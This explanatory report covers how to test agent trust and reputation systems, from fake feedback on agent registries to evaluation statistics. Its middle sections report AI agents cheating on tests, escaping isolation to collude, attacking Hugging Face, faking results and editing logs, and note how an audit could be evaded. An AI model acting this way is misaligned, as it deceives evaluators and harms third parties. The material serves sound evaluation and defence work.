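| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

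Across the three blockchains, flagged reviewers wrote about 92 per cent of the feedback. Removing their feedback would leave 82 per cent of the rated agents with none.

Some agents had feedback from both flagged and other reviewers, so Xiong and colleagues could compare their scores before and after removing the flagged records. On Ethereum, the scores of 144 such agents that offered a service fell by a median of 15.9 points, which suggests that someone had been promoting them. The median score rose by 9.1 points on BSC and by only 0.2 on Base, so flagged feedback was not always praise. Each score averages numbers that measure different things, so part of each change may come from a change in which measures were averaged.

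Groups of reviewers that shared a funder behaved very differently. On Ethereum, a group of nine accounts wrote 90 records about just three agents, and almost nine in ten gave a score of 100. On BSC, a group of 20 accounts wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all feedback there, and most of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then made no further transactions.

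The Ethereum group looks like ordinary promotion. The purpose of the other two is less clear, and some of this feedback may come from programs that rate every agent they find. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no link to a registration file.

Accounts with the same funder may have different owners, since an exchange may send many unrelated customers their first currency from one account. The method also misses an attacker who funds each account from a different source. The flagged shares could therefore be too high or too low, and Xiong and colleagues describe the groups only as candidates for coordinated campaigns.

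Evidence that does not depend on this method also suggests that the feedback is unreliable. At least 98.7 per cent of the records on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8 per cent of reviewers had never made the kind of USDC (digital dollar) payment that agents normally use. Claimed proof of payment was not a sign of honesty there, since the flagged share was 92.6 per cent both for records with such proof and for records with no evidence of any dealing.

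### How one rating moves a score

A plain mean is easy to manipulate, especially if the registry accepts numbers of any size. Suppose an agent has honest ratings of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, so its mean and median are both 70. An attacker wants to raise the mean to 90 with one extra rating. If there are n ratings with a mean of m, and the target is t, the attacker has to enter

(n + 1) × t − n × m = 6 × 90 − 5 × 70 = 190.

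The registry accepts a rating of 190 because it doesn't cap ratings at 100. The mean rises to 90, while the median rises only to 72.5. More honest ratings don't protect the mean, since the attacker can enter a more extreme number. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9, and a single entry of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting rating values and using a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values. These changes would stop an attack that uses a single huge number, but not an attacker with many accounts. If the registry rejected numbers above 100, the attacker in the example would need ten ratings of 100 to raise the mean to 90. Raising the median to 90 would take only five, which would cost less than two cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues therefore also recommend tying feedback to verified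 payments and limiting the influence of accounts that share a funder.

Deceiving a buyer may cost more than changing an average rating, because a buyer that counts only reviewers it trusts would ignore the fake ratings. Xiong and colleagues point out that the typical paid agent on Base had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one record. But that is the agent's total known income, and a false rating might bring in much less. They did not investigate whether anyone lost money because of manipulated scores.

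### Ratings based on payments

Reviews are easy to fake because they cost little to write. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating ratings from payments instead. Its dataset contains 66 million payments that buyers made through x402, a system that lets software pay for individual web requests, over 157 days from March to August 2026. The payments totalled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

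Anduin starts from the providers a buyer has already paid, finds their other customers, and checks which new providers those customers have paid. The amounts paid along each path limit how much that path can add to a new provider's rating. Counting payments would not work, because a provider can pay itself from other accounts and lose only the fees.

Suppose a buyer has paid provider P $4. One of P's other customers has paid $8 each to P and a new provider, Q, and a second customer has paid them $1 each. In the simplest version of Anduin, Q's rating is 4, limited by the buyer's $4 payment to P. The version that performed best multiplies this limit by the number of P's other customers who have also paid Q. There are two here, so the limit and Q's rating are both 8.

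If Q is a fraud, its owner can create fake customers and have them pay Q any amount, because the money stays with the owner. But these payments count only if the fake customers also pay P, and the owner cannot get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake provider's rating cannot exceed the amount its owner has paid to providers outside its control.

Ramji and colleagues tested the method on 813 buyers who went on to pay an established provider they had not used before. The best version ranked that provider first for 22.8 per cent of the buyers. They then added a fake provider to the data and calculated that making it the top recommendation for all 813 would cost at least $8,259, or 20 per cent of what these buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. A simpler method that counts shared customers predicted the buyers' choices about equally well, but manipulating it would cost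 only $358.

The 20 per cent figure makes Anduin look safer than it may be, because an attacker doesn't need to reach every buyer. Becoming the top recommendation for just the largest buyer cost $291, or 2.3 per cent of the $12,612 the buyer had spent. Reaching the top five for all 813 buyers cost $1,661.

The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. A seller could break this assumption by first earning money from cheap services that it delivers honestly, as the sellers in Kerr and Cohen's value-imbalance attack did. Ramji and colleagues calculated the costs for simulated attackers, and no real attacker has yet had a reason to study the system.

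The researchers did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the currency used for most of these payments. Circle has a commercial interest in showing that payment records are useful, so it would help if independent researchers repeated the analysis, which they could do with public blockchain data.

### Correcting a simulation with live data

Registry data can replace several of the guesses in a simulation, most easily the cost of a fake rating. For $10, an attacker could buy about 3,700 ratings on Base but only about 180 on Ethereum. A defence that works at the Ethereum price may fail at the Base price, so a tester should simulate both prices.

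Buyers on live registries may also have little feedback to use. About 12,000 unflagged records cover some 6,000 agents, an average of two per agent. Even among agents that list a service, only about one in ten has any unflagged feedback. In contrast, agents in the simulations by Ren and colleagues routinely rated their partners. A trust model that works well with that much feedback may be of little use when most providers have none.

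Tests of AgentValve, a payment system by Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), show how much a realistic network can change a result. Agents set limits on how far they trust one another, and a payment goes through only if chains of trust can cover the amount. Adding up to 10,000 fake identities did not increase the amount that honest clients could lose at any one time, but losses could still build up if buyers missed the deadline for reporting fraud.

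On an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, the AgentValve defence found a route for all 100 test payments. On a network of 1,055 agents built from real Ethereum transactions, averaging about 1.5 links per agent, it found a route for only half of them under the same settings. Most of the failures occurred because no route in the network could have carried the payment. Testing on the artificial network alone would not have revealed that the defence currently blocks many ordinary payments.

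The simulated mix of attackers also needs correcting. The largest flagged groups in the registries gave similar scores to many agents, unlike the slanderers and colluders in Chard and colleagues' simulation. A tester can add such groups to a simulation as scripted adversaries, for example 80 accounts that each give ten top ratings and then disappear. Chard and colleagues' service, Cairn, failed when about half of the raters were dishonest. If most of the flagged reviewers are Sybils, the share in the live registries is well above that.

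Xiong and colleagues offer their dataset on request. A tester who uses it to set up a simulation should hold some of the data back to check the result. For example, the tester could choose the settings using two of the blockchains and see how well the simulation reproduces the third. The match may well be poor, since BSC had 76 reviewers with an average of 387 records each and Ethereum had 618 with an average of five. In that case, the tester should report results for each blockchain separately, because an average across them wouldn't describe any real market.

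### What the registries cannot supply

The registries show only the attacks that people have found worthwhile under the current rules. At present, most agents handle little money and the registries have few defences, so attackers have no reason to hide, and many fund their accounts from a single source. If the registries limited each funder's influence, attackers could fund their accounts separately, and the patterns from May 2026 would no longer be a good guide. Testers can therefore use copies of observed attacks as a minimum test, but they still need adaptive attackers with a budget.

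Sellers who cheat their clients are also hard to find in the registries. A payment record shows that a buyer paid, but not whether the seller delivered what it promised, so nobody can use these records to measure, for example, how common reputation lag or value imbalance is.

The most important information missing from live registries is each agent's true quality. Ramji and colleagues counted a recommendation as correct if the buyer went on to pay that provider, even if the provider then did poor work. The validation registry might eventually help, but its checks will be only as reliable as the validators.

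In the meantime, testers can collect some of this information themselves by hiring a random sample of registered agents for tasks with known answers. At the median x402 price of one cent, a thousand purchases would cost $10. The tester could then compare each agent's results with its rating and use the range of quality in the sample to set up the simulation. The purchases should come from ordinary-looking accounts, since an agent that recognises a tester may work more carefully. This approach suits simple services such as price lookups, but research or advice would be as hard for the tester to judge as for any other client.

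## Keeping entrants and agents from gaming the test

A test score means little if someone can raise it without making the agent better at judging, choosing or treating its partners. Designers can do this before the test by fitting the agent to the details of the rules. An LLM agent can do it by itself during the test, by looking for the answers or interfering with the scoring. ART entrants did a lot of fitting, all of it allowed. Tampering became a practical concern only with LLM agents, and it can distort a score far more than fitting can.

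### Fitting an agent to the rules

Under ART's error formula, an honest opinion is typically off by (s + a / C) times the painting's value, where s is expertise, C is the money spent and a is a constant, set at 0.5 in 2006. The table shows how the error falls as spending rises.

| Money spent (C) | Strong appraiser (s = 0.1) | Average appraiser (s = 0.5) | Weak appraiser (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
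| 1 | 60% | 100% | 150% |
| 2 | 35% | 75% | 125% |
| 4 | 22.5% | 62.5% | 112.5% |
| 10 | 15% | 55% | 105% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 52.5% | 102.5% |

The first few units of money spent on an appraisal provide most of its accuracy. Raising spending from 1 to 4 cuts the error by 37.5 percentage points, while raising it from 10 to 20 cuts only 2.5. Teacy and colleagues plotted how error falls with spending and had IAM spend 4 on each of its own appraisals. This was a convenient compromise rather than an exact optimum, since spending 10 would have cut a strong appraiser's error by another third.

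An agent's spending on opinions could greatly affect its earnings. In the 2006 final, producing opinions, including those it sold, cost IAM about 5 units per client. It cost Joey, which finished last, about 18. At IAM's rate, Joey would have saved about 14,000 units per game, enough to finish second, provided that its slightly less accurate appraisals had not lost it clients.

Every competitor had to do this work, whatever its trust model. But choosing C requires no information about any other agent, so it has nothing to do with trust.

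The curve did make other appraisers' opinions worth buying. Suppose an average appraiser has 14 units to spend on a painting. If it spends all 14 on its own opinion, its typical error is about 54 per cent. If it spends 4 on its own opinion and pays 10 for that of an equally skilled, honest rival who also spends 4, the average of the two opinions has a typical error of about 44 per cent. A designer could keep this incentive to find honest rivals and remove the irrelevant work by fixing what appraisers spend on their own paintings, while leaving sellers free to do careless work for others.

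Fixing one flaw in the rules can create another. If the engine draws expertise at random, a lucky appraiser may be strong in most eras. A later version of the game removed this luck by giving every appraiser the same expertise values in a different order. But each appraiser could then tell from its own values which ones its rivals had, though not in which eras. If the values ran from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, an appraiser that had worked out nine of a rival's values could deduce the tenth without any deal or report. ART's free certainty statements had already revealed similar information.

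Giving appraisers different lists with the same average would not close the loophole, because anyone who knows nine values and the average can calculate the tenth. It is safer to draw each list independently and replay the game, rotating the lists until every appraiser has had each one. With five appraisers, this takes five games instead of one.

### Agents that interfere with the evaluation

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

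METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

- Counting it as failure, METR's usual method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.
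- Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable measurements.

METR considers none of these figures robust, and how the model compares with its rivals depends on which one is used. The lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026). The highest would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

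A much more serious case followed in July. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of test software through a given weakness and retrieve a string of data as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

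The agents seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers. Errors in the benchmark had left many of them with tasks that nobody could solve in the required way. Within hours, they found a way to produce the right strings without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each string. They therefore spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not implemented, as far as METR could establish. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

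Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked only at a period that OpenAI had defined. They had AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, read much of the material in about 1,300 very long transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, adds in a summary that the main model involved was an internal one and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often released models would go this far.

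Less dramatic cheating is common. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a test of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, with every run audited. Without instructions against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly.

Cheating rates vary widely between models and between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that rates on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured 4.1 per cent for the same Claude model and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats, which is a reason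 not to treat a cheating rate as a fixed trait of the model.

Nobody appears to have reported an agent tampering with a test of trust or reputation. The nearest case is the market built by Lei and colleagues, where LLM sellers exploited weaknesses in the ratings to cheat simulated buyers, not the researchers scoring the market. The need to protect reputation tests from tampering is therefore an inference from other kinds of tests, mostly of coding and hacking.

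How well the inference holds depends on what the testbed lets agents do. An agent that can only pick a seller from a list and submit a rating has almost nothing to tamper with, while one with a command line is in much the same position as the agents in METR's tests.

Reputation tests have an additional weakness because their agents need to communicate. Copies of the same model could use their reports on sellers to pass on information about the test. They could also favour one another, and a tester might then credit the reputation system with the resulting cooperation. METR found that a general inclination to help their "peers" was one reason OpenAI's agents joined the attack.

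### Scenarios that entrants have not seen

The usual remedy for fitting is a held-out scenario, a test situation that entrants have not seen while building their agents. In a game like ART, the organisers could keep the error formula and change its constant, *a*. If *a* were 2, a strong appraiser that still spent 4 would have a typical error of 60 per cent, while spending 16 would reduce it to 22.5 per cent. If the organisers announce *a* at the start of each game, an agent that calculates its spending will adapt, unlike one hard-coded to spend 4.

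The drop in an agent's score from practice scenarios to unseen ones shows how closely its designer fitted it to the practice material. Such overfitting was also a problem in the Concordia Contest, a later competition for LLM agents.

A scenario may be in a language model's training data even if the model's designer does not know the scenario. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports on a test by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI, had to find weaknesses that the testers had planted in publicly available software. Memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though the instructions explicitly forbade it. Cutting off internet access does not help, because the memorised code is already in the model.

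Some reputation tests may have the same problem. Wang and colleagues drew many of their questions from Epinions and other public networks, and the models may have seen some of those ratings in training. Reusing ART's 2006 settings would also be risky, because the paper recommending that an appraiser spend 4 has been public for about twenty years.

Organisers have to keep writing new held-out scenarios because entrants learn something about a scenario from each score they receive, and running it through a commercial model exposes it to the company that provides the model. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes, such as impossible tasks, which may encourage agents to cheat. An independent team should therefore check that an honest agent can succeed in each scenario, and the organisers should publish the scenarios once they retire them.

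Organisers should keep the market in which they will test agents secret from entrants. They can still tell attackers how the trust model they face works, and they should do so.

### A scorer and records beyond the agent's reach

Unseen scenarios do little to prevent tampering, because an agent with access to the answers can look them up even for a scenario it has never seen. The tester has to keep the providers' true qualities and the scoring program on a separate machine that the agent cannot contact. Running the scoring program only after shutting the agent down gives further protection.

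The records need the same protection. In at least 96 of the transcripts from the July incident, METR found faked results that misrepresented what an agent had done. All the examples METR saw were small trials. Some agents also edited logs they could reach, but the transcripts did not come from those logs. According to Greenblatt, the investigators saw no agent successfully alter the transcripts' source during the period they examined.

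A market test has an advantage here because it does not need to rely on records made by the agent's own machine. As in ART, a central program can carry every purchase, rating and message, and keep its own copy.

The tester can also check for leaks by running the same market twice with identical records and reports, but swapping the hidden qualities of two providers the second time. The swap changes nothing the agent is allowed to see before its first deal. If the agent's first choice still follows the hidden qualities over many repetitions, it has found a way to read them.

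Isolating agents makes the test less realistic. An agent that normally searches the web, keeps files and runs programs may choose partners less well without these tools, and its score would then not reflect how it performs for clients. The tester can build simulated versions of the tools, but this takes time and may introduce new flaws. Isolation can also fail, as it did at OpenAI.

Telling agents not to cheat takes almost no effort, but it should supplement isolation rather than replace it. In the study by Kouremetis, instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But even under the strictest instructions, eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given instructions. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, which is harder to block by cutting off the internet.

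### Auditing saved runs

Even a careful tester may miss a flaw, so someone should check the records after the test. Teacy and colleagues did this for the 2006 ART final and found that all five finalists had sent more opinions than other agents had paid for. If the buyers had paid for every opinion, IAM would still have won, but by 4 per cent instead of 28, and Frost, which came third, would have swapped places with Joey, which came last. Teacy and colleagues could not tell whether the testbed, the agents or both had caused the discrepancy. They also note that buyers may not have asked for the extra opinions, in which case charging for them would be unfair.

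Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, propose a more systematic audit, which leaves the recorded score unchanged and reports whether to believe it. The audit makes four checks:

- It runs the benchmark's own grader again on the saved output, to see whether the result holds.
- It traces the values in the answer back through the run, to see whether the agent worked them out.
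- It compares the agent's final claim of success with the outcome.
- It has the agent repeat the task five times, to see whether the result is stable.

Sediqin and colleagues applied the audit to Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks in a command-line environment. The table combines their results for five agents on each benchmark. A single pass could fail several checks.

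| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Not confirmed by the grader | 34 | 24 |
| Answer not traced to real work | 31 | 19 |
| Serious false claim by the agent | 7 | 12 |
| Unstable result | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The agents did not necessarily cheat in all the other passes. An unstable pass may be honest but lucky, and some passes failed the audit because it could not re-run the grader or reach a verdict on the answer. The audit marks an answer as unearned when the saved run shows no sign of the necessary work, which does not prove that the agent intended to cheat.

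False accusations seem rare. Sediqin and colleagues checked 87 verdicts of unearned answers by hand and upheld them all. Missed cases are a bigger concern. The researchers planted the correct answer in runs that had passed the tracing check. The check then flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which the answer had no visible source, but only 2 of the 45 in which a program in the run had written it out. An agent that knew about the audit could easily evade it by having a program write out the answer.

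The audit also requires complete saved runs and a grader that works offline. Eleven of the 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam had no such grader. The stability check needs five runs per task, which may be the largest expense. Two of the checks rely on a language model to judge unclear evidence, although the grader and stability checks accounted for 77 per cent of the rejections on Agents' Last Exam and 87 per cent on Terminal-Bench.

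The same approach could work for a reputation test, though Sediqin and colleagues did not try it on one. The tester would recompute the accuracy and utility scores from the saved choices, then check whether the agent had seen enough to support its judgements. For example, an agent with no information about five providers has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking them correctly. One such ranking could easily be luck in a test with hundreds of runs, but several from the same agent would justify a closer look.

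### Publishing a score for each treatment of cheating

After an audit finds cheating, the tester must decide how to count it. Suppose two agents each complete 100 runs. Agent A cheats in 30 runs, and of the other 70 it succeeds in 50 and fails in 20. Agent B never cheats and succeeds in 60.

| Treatment of cheating | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 50% | 60% |
| Left out | 71% | 60% |
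| Counted as success | 80% | 60% |

Without cheating, A would have succeeded in between 50 and 80 of its runs, so nobody can say which agent is more capable. Leaving out the runs in which A cheated is fair only if its other runs were just as difficult. If A cheats mainly on hard tasks, the remaining runs are easier than average, and its 71 per cent success rate on them overstates its ability. The tester can reduce this problem by leaving out the same tasks for B.

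Publishing all three scores, as METR did, lets readers see how much the result depends on the treatment chosen. A client who needs honest work should look at the first row, while someone worried about what A might achieve by any means should look at the last. Three scores may not produce a clear winner, so competition organisers should announce in advance which treatment will decide the prize. None of the scores corrects for cheating that the audit missed.

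### Whether exploiting the rules is part of the skill

An entrant might reply that a test should reward agents for working out the rules and exploiting them, because markets do. This is partly right, since a client wants its trading agent to notice when extra spending stops being worthwhile, and a test with adaptive adversaries depends on attackers looking for loopholes.

The argument depends on whether the exploit would work in the market that the test represents. Real businesses also reach a point where extra spending adds little, so an ART agent's ability to find a sensible budget would carry over, but the number 4 would not. Inferring rivals' expertise from a shared list would not carry over either, because real competitors do not have identical sets of skills. The false advertising in Lei and colleagues' market would work in many real markets, so a tester should count it as a result.

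An agent that reads the providers' true qualities from the tester's files is doing something it couldn't do in a real marketplace, where no such list exists. An agent could break into a real platform and change its ratings, but a test of judgement measures that ability poorly. A tester who wants to measure it should run a separate security test that explicitly permits such attacks.

A tester has to judge separately whether the agent followed its instructions and whether the score still measures the intended ability. Help Net Security notes that when GLM-5.3 first used remembered code, its instructions did not forbid it. The results could still mislead anyone who wanted to know how well the model finds weaknesses in unfamiliar software.

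Testers should record attempts to cheat, even failed ones, because an agent that ignores a tester's limits may also ignore a client's. The wording of a task and errors in it can affect how often agents cheat, so comparisons between agents are fair only if they received the same tasks and instructions.

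## Telling real differences from chance

Even in a test that nobody has gamed, a few lucky games may lift a weak agent above a better one. In the 2006 ART final, five agents played ten games against one another, and the organisers ranked them by average profit. The table gives the averages that Teacy and colleagues published. The last column shows the estimated number of games each agent would have to play to confirm its lead over the agent below it.

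| Agent | Average profit | Lead over next agent | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | 131,583 | 28,560 | 12 |
| Neil | 103,023 | 446 | 49,000 |
| Frost | 102,577 | 1,166 | 7,200 |
| Sabatini | 101,411 | 8,932 | 123 |
| Joey | 92,479 | – | – |

Ten games were nearly enough to confirm the winner, but nowhere near enough to separate the middle three.

### How many games a ranking needs

The estimates in the table use a standard formula for comparing two averages:

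n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

Here n is the number of games per agent, δ is the true gap between the two agents, and σ is the standard deviation of an agent's profit from game to game. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, which means the test wrongly reports a difference in one out of 20 comparisons between equally good agents. The value 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so it detects a gap of size δ four times out of five.

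Teacy and colleagues gave no standard deviations, so the table uses an assumed value of 25,000, roughly a quarter of a typical finalist's profit. The number of games needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. Confirming IAM's lead would take 48 games if the true value were 50,000, and three if it were 12,500.

No plausible value would make the comparison between Neil and Frost worthwhile. *Evolutionary-inspired approach to compare trust models in agent simulations* (Carbo and Molina, 2015) reports that a 2006 game could last up to an hour, so 49,000 games played one after another could take more than five years. They would confirm a 0.4 per cent difference in profit, which hardly anyone choosing a trust model would care about. Testers should decide beforehand the smallest difference worth detecting, and report agents that are closer than that as tied.

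The formula also assumes that the two agents' results are independent. In ART they were not, because the appraisers shared a fixed number of clients, so when one agent gained, others tended to lose. If the five profits added up to the same total in every game, the number of games needed would rise by a quarter, which for IAM's lead means 15 games instead of 12.

If five equally good agents played ten games each, with the same assumed standard deviation, the top agent would lead the runner-up by about 5,300 on average by luck alone. IAM's lead was more than five times that. Among four equally good agents, the gap between first and last would typically be about 16,000, but the four losing finalists were only 10,500 apart. The averages therefore give no good reason to think that Joey, who finished last, was worse than Neil, who finished second.

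Carbo and Molina later ran the same five agents under the 2006 settings. IAM won again, but with 114,753, and Sabatini came last instead of Joey. Carbo and Molina state that this matches the official ranking, in which they place Joey second. But Joey has the lowest average in the table from Teacy and colleagues, so the two accounts agree only on the winner.

A single game can't show how much results vary. In *A cognitive trust and reputation model for the ART testbed*, Gómez, Carbó and Benac Earle (2008) describe two Spanish ART competitions. Their agent won the first without using reputation, in games with only a handful of agents. A version that used reputation won a combined game with more than 20 agents. This fits the idea that reputation matters more in large populations, but they rightly say that they would need more experiments to support it.

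Later competitions have run many more games and still produced near-ties. ANAC's *Tournament 19203 Results*, from a competition for negotiating agents, lists 380 results for each agent. The top two agents averaged 10,694 and 10,620, with standard deviations of 836 and 854. If the results were independent, the gap of 74 would be only 1.2 times its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone. Confirming a gap this small would take about 2,000 results per agent.

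### Luck in the expertise an appraiser receives

Much of the variation between ART games in 2006 came from the random allocation of expertise. If the engine draws an appraiser's value of s for each era uniformly from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, where a lower value means a stronger appraiser, the appraiser's average over the ten eras has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. Among five appraisers, the highest and lowest averages typically differ by 0.21.

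An appraiser that spends 4 units of money on each opinion has a typical error of (s + 0.125) times the painting's value. The luckiest of the five would be off by about 57 per cent on average and the unluckiest by about 78 per cent, before either had made any decisions about trust. The difference grows during the game because better appraisals bring more clients in the next turn.

Giving every appraiser the same ten values in a different order removes more of this luck than matching only the average of their values, because two appraisers with the same average may still have unequal chances of doing well.

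For example, one appraiser might have an s of 0.55 in every era, while another has 0.1 in five eras and 1 in the other five. Suppose both can buy opinions from an honest seller whose typical error is 22.5 per cent. The first needs help with every painting, and the second only with paintings from its five weak eras. With the best weights, both have typical errors of about 22 per cent. But at 10 units of money per opinion, the first pays twice as much for help, and it has no strong era in which to sell good opinions.

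The 2007 competition used twelve games in three conditions, and its results were steadier than those of 2006. Fairer allocation probably helped, but the 2007 games also had many more agents, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

A tester can measure the effect of a single factor, such as expertise, by repeating a game with everything else fixed. Suppose an agent's profit has a standard deviation of 25,000 when everything varies and 20,000 when only expertise varies. Expertise, including its interactions with other factors, then accounts for 20,000² / 25,000², or 64 per cent, of the variance. *Efficient Statistical Methods for Evaluating Trading Agent Performance* (Sodomka, Collins and Gini, 2007) used this method in a different competition and found that demand generally influenced prices much more than supply did.

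### Replaying the same conditions

Sodomka and colleagues' main proposal was to compare agents under identical conditions. They worked with a contest in which six agents run competing manufacturers, buying components and selling finished products for a simulated year. A game took nearly an hour, and supply, demand, interest rates and other conditions varied at random. The researchers changed the server so that a tester could repeat any of 37 random processes from one game to the next.

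They then compared the 2005 and 2006 versions of TacTex, the agent that had won in both years. Each version played 40 games, one under each of the same 40 sets of market conditions. The standard deviation of the difference in profit was much smaller than with unrelated conditions, so a tester would need fewer games to detect a given improvement.

In another experiment, six agents ran 20 times under each of five fixed sets of market conditions. Their profits had standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.1, compared with 3.5 to 6.6 when conditions varied. For the 2006 version of TacTex, the standard deviation fell from 5.56 to 0.99, so changes in market conditions had accounted for about 97 per cent of the variance in its profits.

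In ART, a tester could let Neil play a game and then replay it with Frost in Neil's place, keeping the expertise, the paintings and the other four appraisers the same. If δ is again the true gap and σ_d is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair, the number of pairs needed is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ_d² / δ².

If 80 per cent of the variance in profit came from conditions that affect both agents equally, pairing would cut the number of games needed per agent by 80 per cent. Detecting a lead as large as IAM's would take three pairs instead of 12 unpaired games per agent, but three pairs are too few to rely on because they give a very poor estimate of σ_d. Detecting the gap between Neil and Frost would still take about 9,900 pairs.

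Pairing helps less when agents react differently to the same conditions. If one agent does well when there are many sellers and the other when there are few, the difference between them will vary from market to market. That variation is useful because it shows that neither agent is better everywhere.

Each random process should also have its own sequence of random numbers. Otherwise, an agent that buys one extra opinion may use up the number that would have set the next painting's value, and the two games will no longer match.

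Some methods take fewer resources than repeating all the conditions, but they have drawbacks. A tester can enter both versions of an agent in the same game, which guarantees identical conditions but lets the versions affect each other. A statistical adjustment for demand also reduces the variation in results, though Sodomka and colleagues found it slightly less effective than repeating all the conditions. Testers may also need to recalculate the adjustment when new strategies enter the market.

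### How an appraiser's own opinion hides a poor trust model

Running more games helps only if the score depends on what the tester wants to measure. In the 2006 final, agents with very different approaches to trust could earn about the same. Other appraisers' opinions made up 39 per cent of Sabatini's costs and 7 per cent of Neil's, yet their profits differed by only 1,612. Joey bought no opinions and still reached the final.

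One reason is that appraisers could include their own opinions in the final appraisal. IAM always did so, to guard against sellers that took the fee and delivered nothing. When an appraiser's own opinion is accurate, its mistakes about other appraisers also matter less.

Suppose an appraiser buys opinions from two honest sellers, a strong one with a typical error of 22.5 per cent and a weak one with 112.5 per cent. A good trust model has learned how accurate each seller is and weights their opinions accordingly. A poor one still uses IAM's starting assumption about unknown sellers, so it weights both opinions equally. The table shows the typical error of the final appraisal.

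| Appraiser's own opinion | Good trust model | Poor trust model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (22.5% error) | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Weak (112.5% error) | 21.7% | 51.2% |
| Not allowed | 22.1% | 57.4% |

When the appraiser knows an era well, the poor model lowers its accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 35 points without its own opinion. When it knows an era badly, its own opinion hides very little of the difference, so a tester can also reveal the difference by giving the agents under test low expertise.

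In a later experiment on the ART testbed, agents were not allowed to use their own opinions, and trust models that had scored about the same under the normal rules now scored differently. The restriction makes the game less realistic, because a real appraiser would use what they know. In a test of judgement, it works best as an addition to games under the normal rules.

The same problem arises when an LLM agent can answer most of the questions it is supposed to delegate, because choosing a bad adviser will then change its score little. The tester should first measure how well each agent does alone, then choose tasks it needs help with.

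### Rankings that depend on the other entrants

Even a precise ranking describes only how agents perform against one set of opponents. Carbo and Molina tested how much the choice of opponents matters for the entrants of 2006, 2007 and 2008. They ran each year's agents together, removed the agent with the lowest earnings and added a copy of the winner. They repeated this until the population stopped changing or kept returning to the same two states.

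| Year | Official winner | Winner's copies at the end | Agent with the most copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | IAM | 0 of 5 | Joey, 5 |
| 2007 | IAM2 | 5–6 of 16 | artgente, 10–11 |
| 2008 | uno2008 | 3–4 of 11 | connected, 7–8 |

The official winner did not take over the population in any of the three years. Artgente had finished only sixth in the 2007 competition. Blizzard had finished third that year but was the fourth agent to drop out, so it placed 13th of 16 in the new ranking. The 2006 and 2008 rankings changed much less.

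Carbo and Molina conclude that IAM2 and uno2008 did well in a varied population but did worse when they met copies of themselves. Other trading competitions provide similar evidence. Sodomka and colleagues cite tests in which an agent's performance fell as more agents of its type joined the game. Stone (2001) reports that ATTac-2000, an agent that competes for hotel rooms, was not designed to play against itself. Eight copies would all want the same rooms and consistently get large negative scores.

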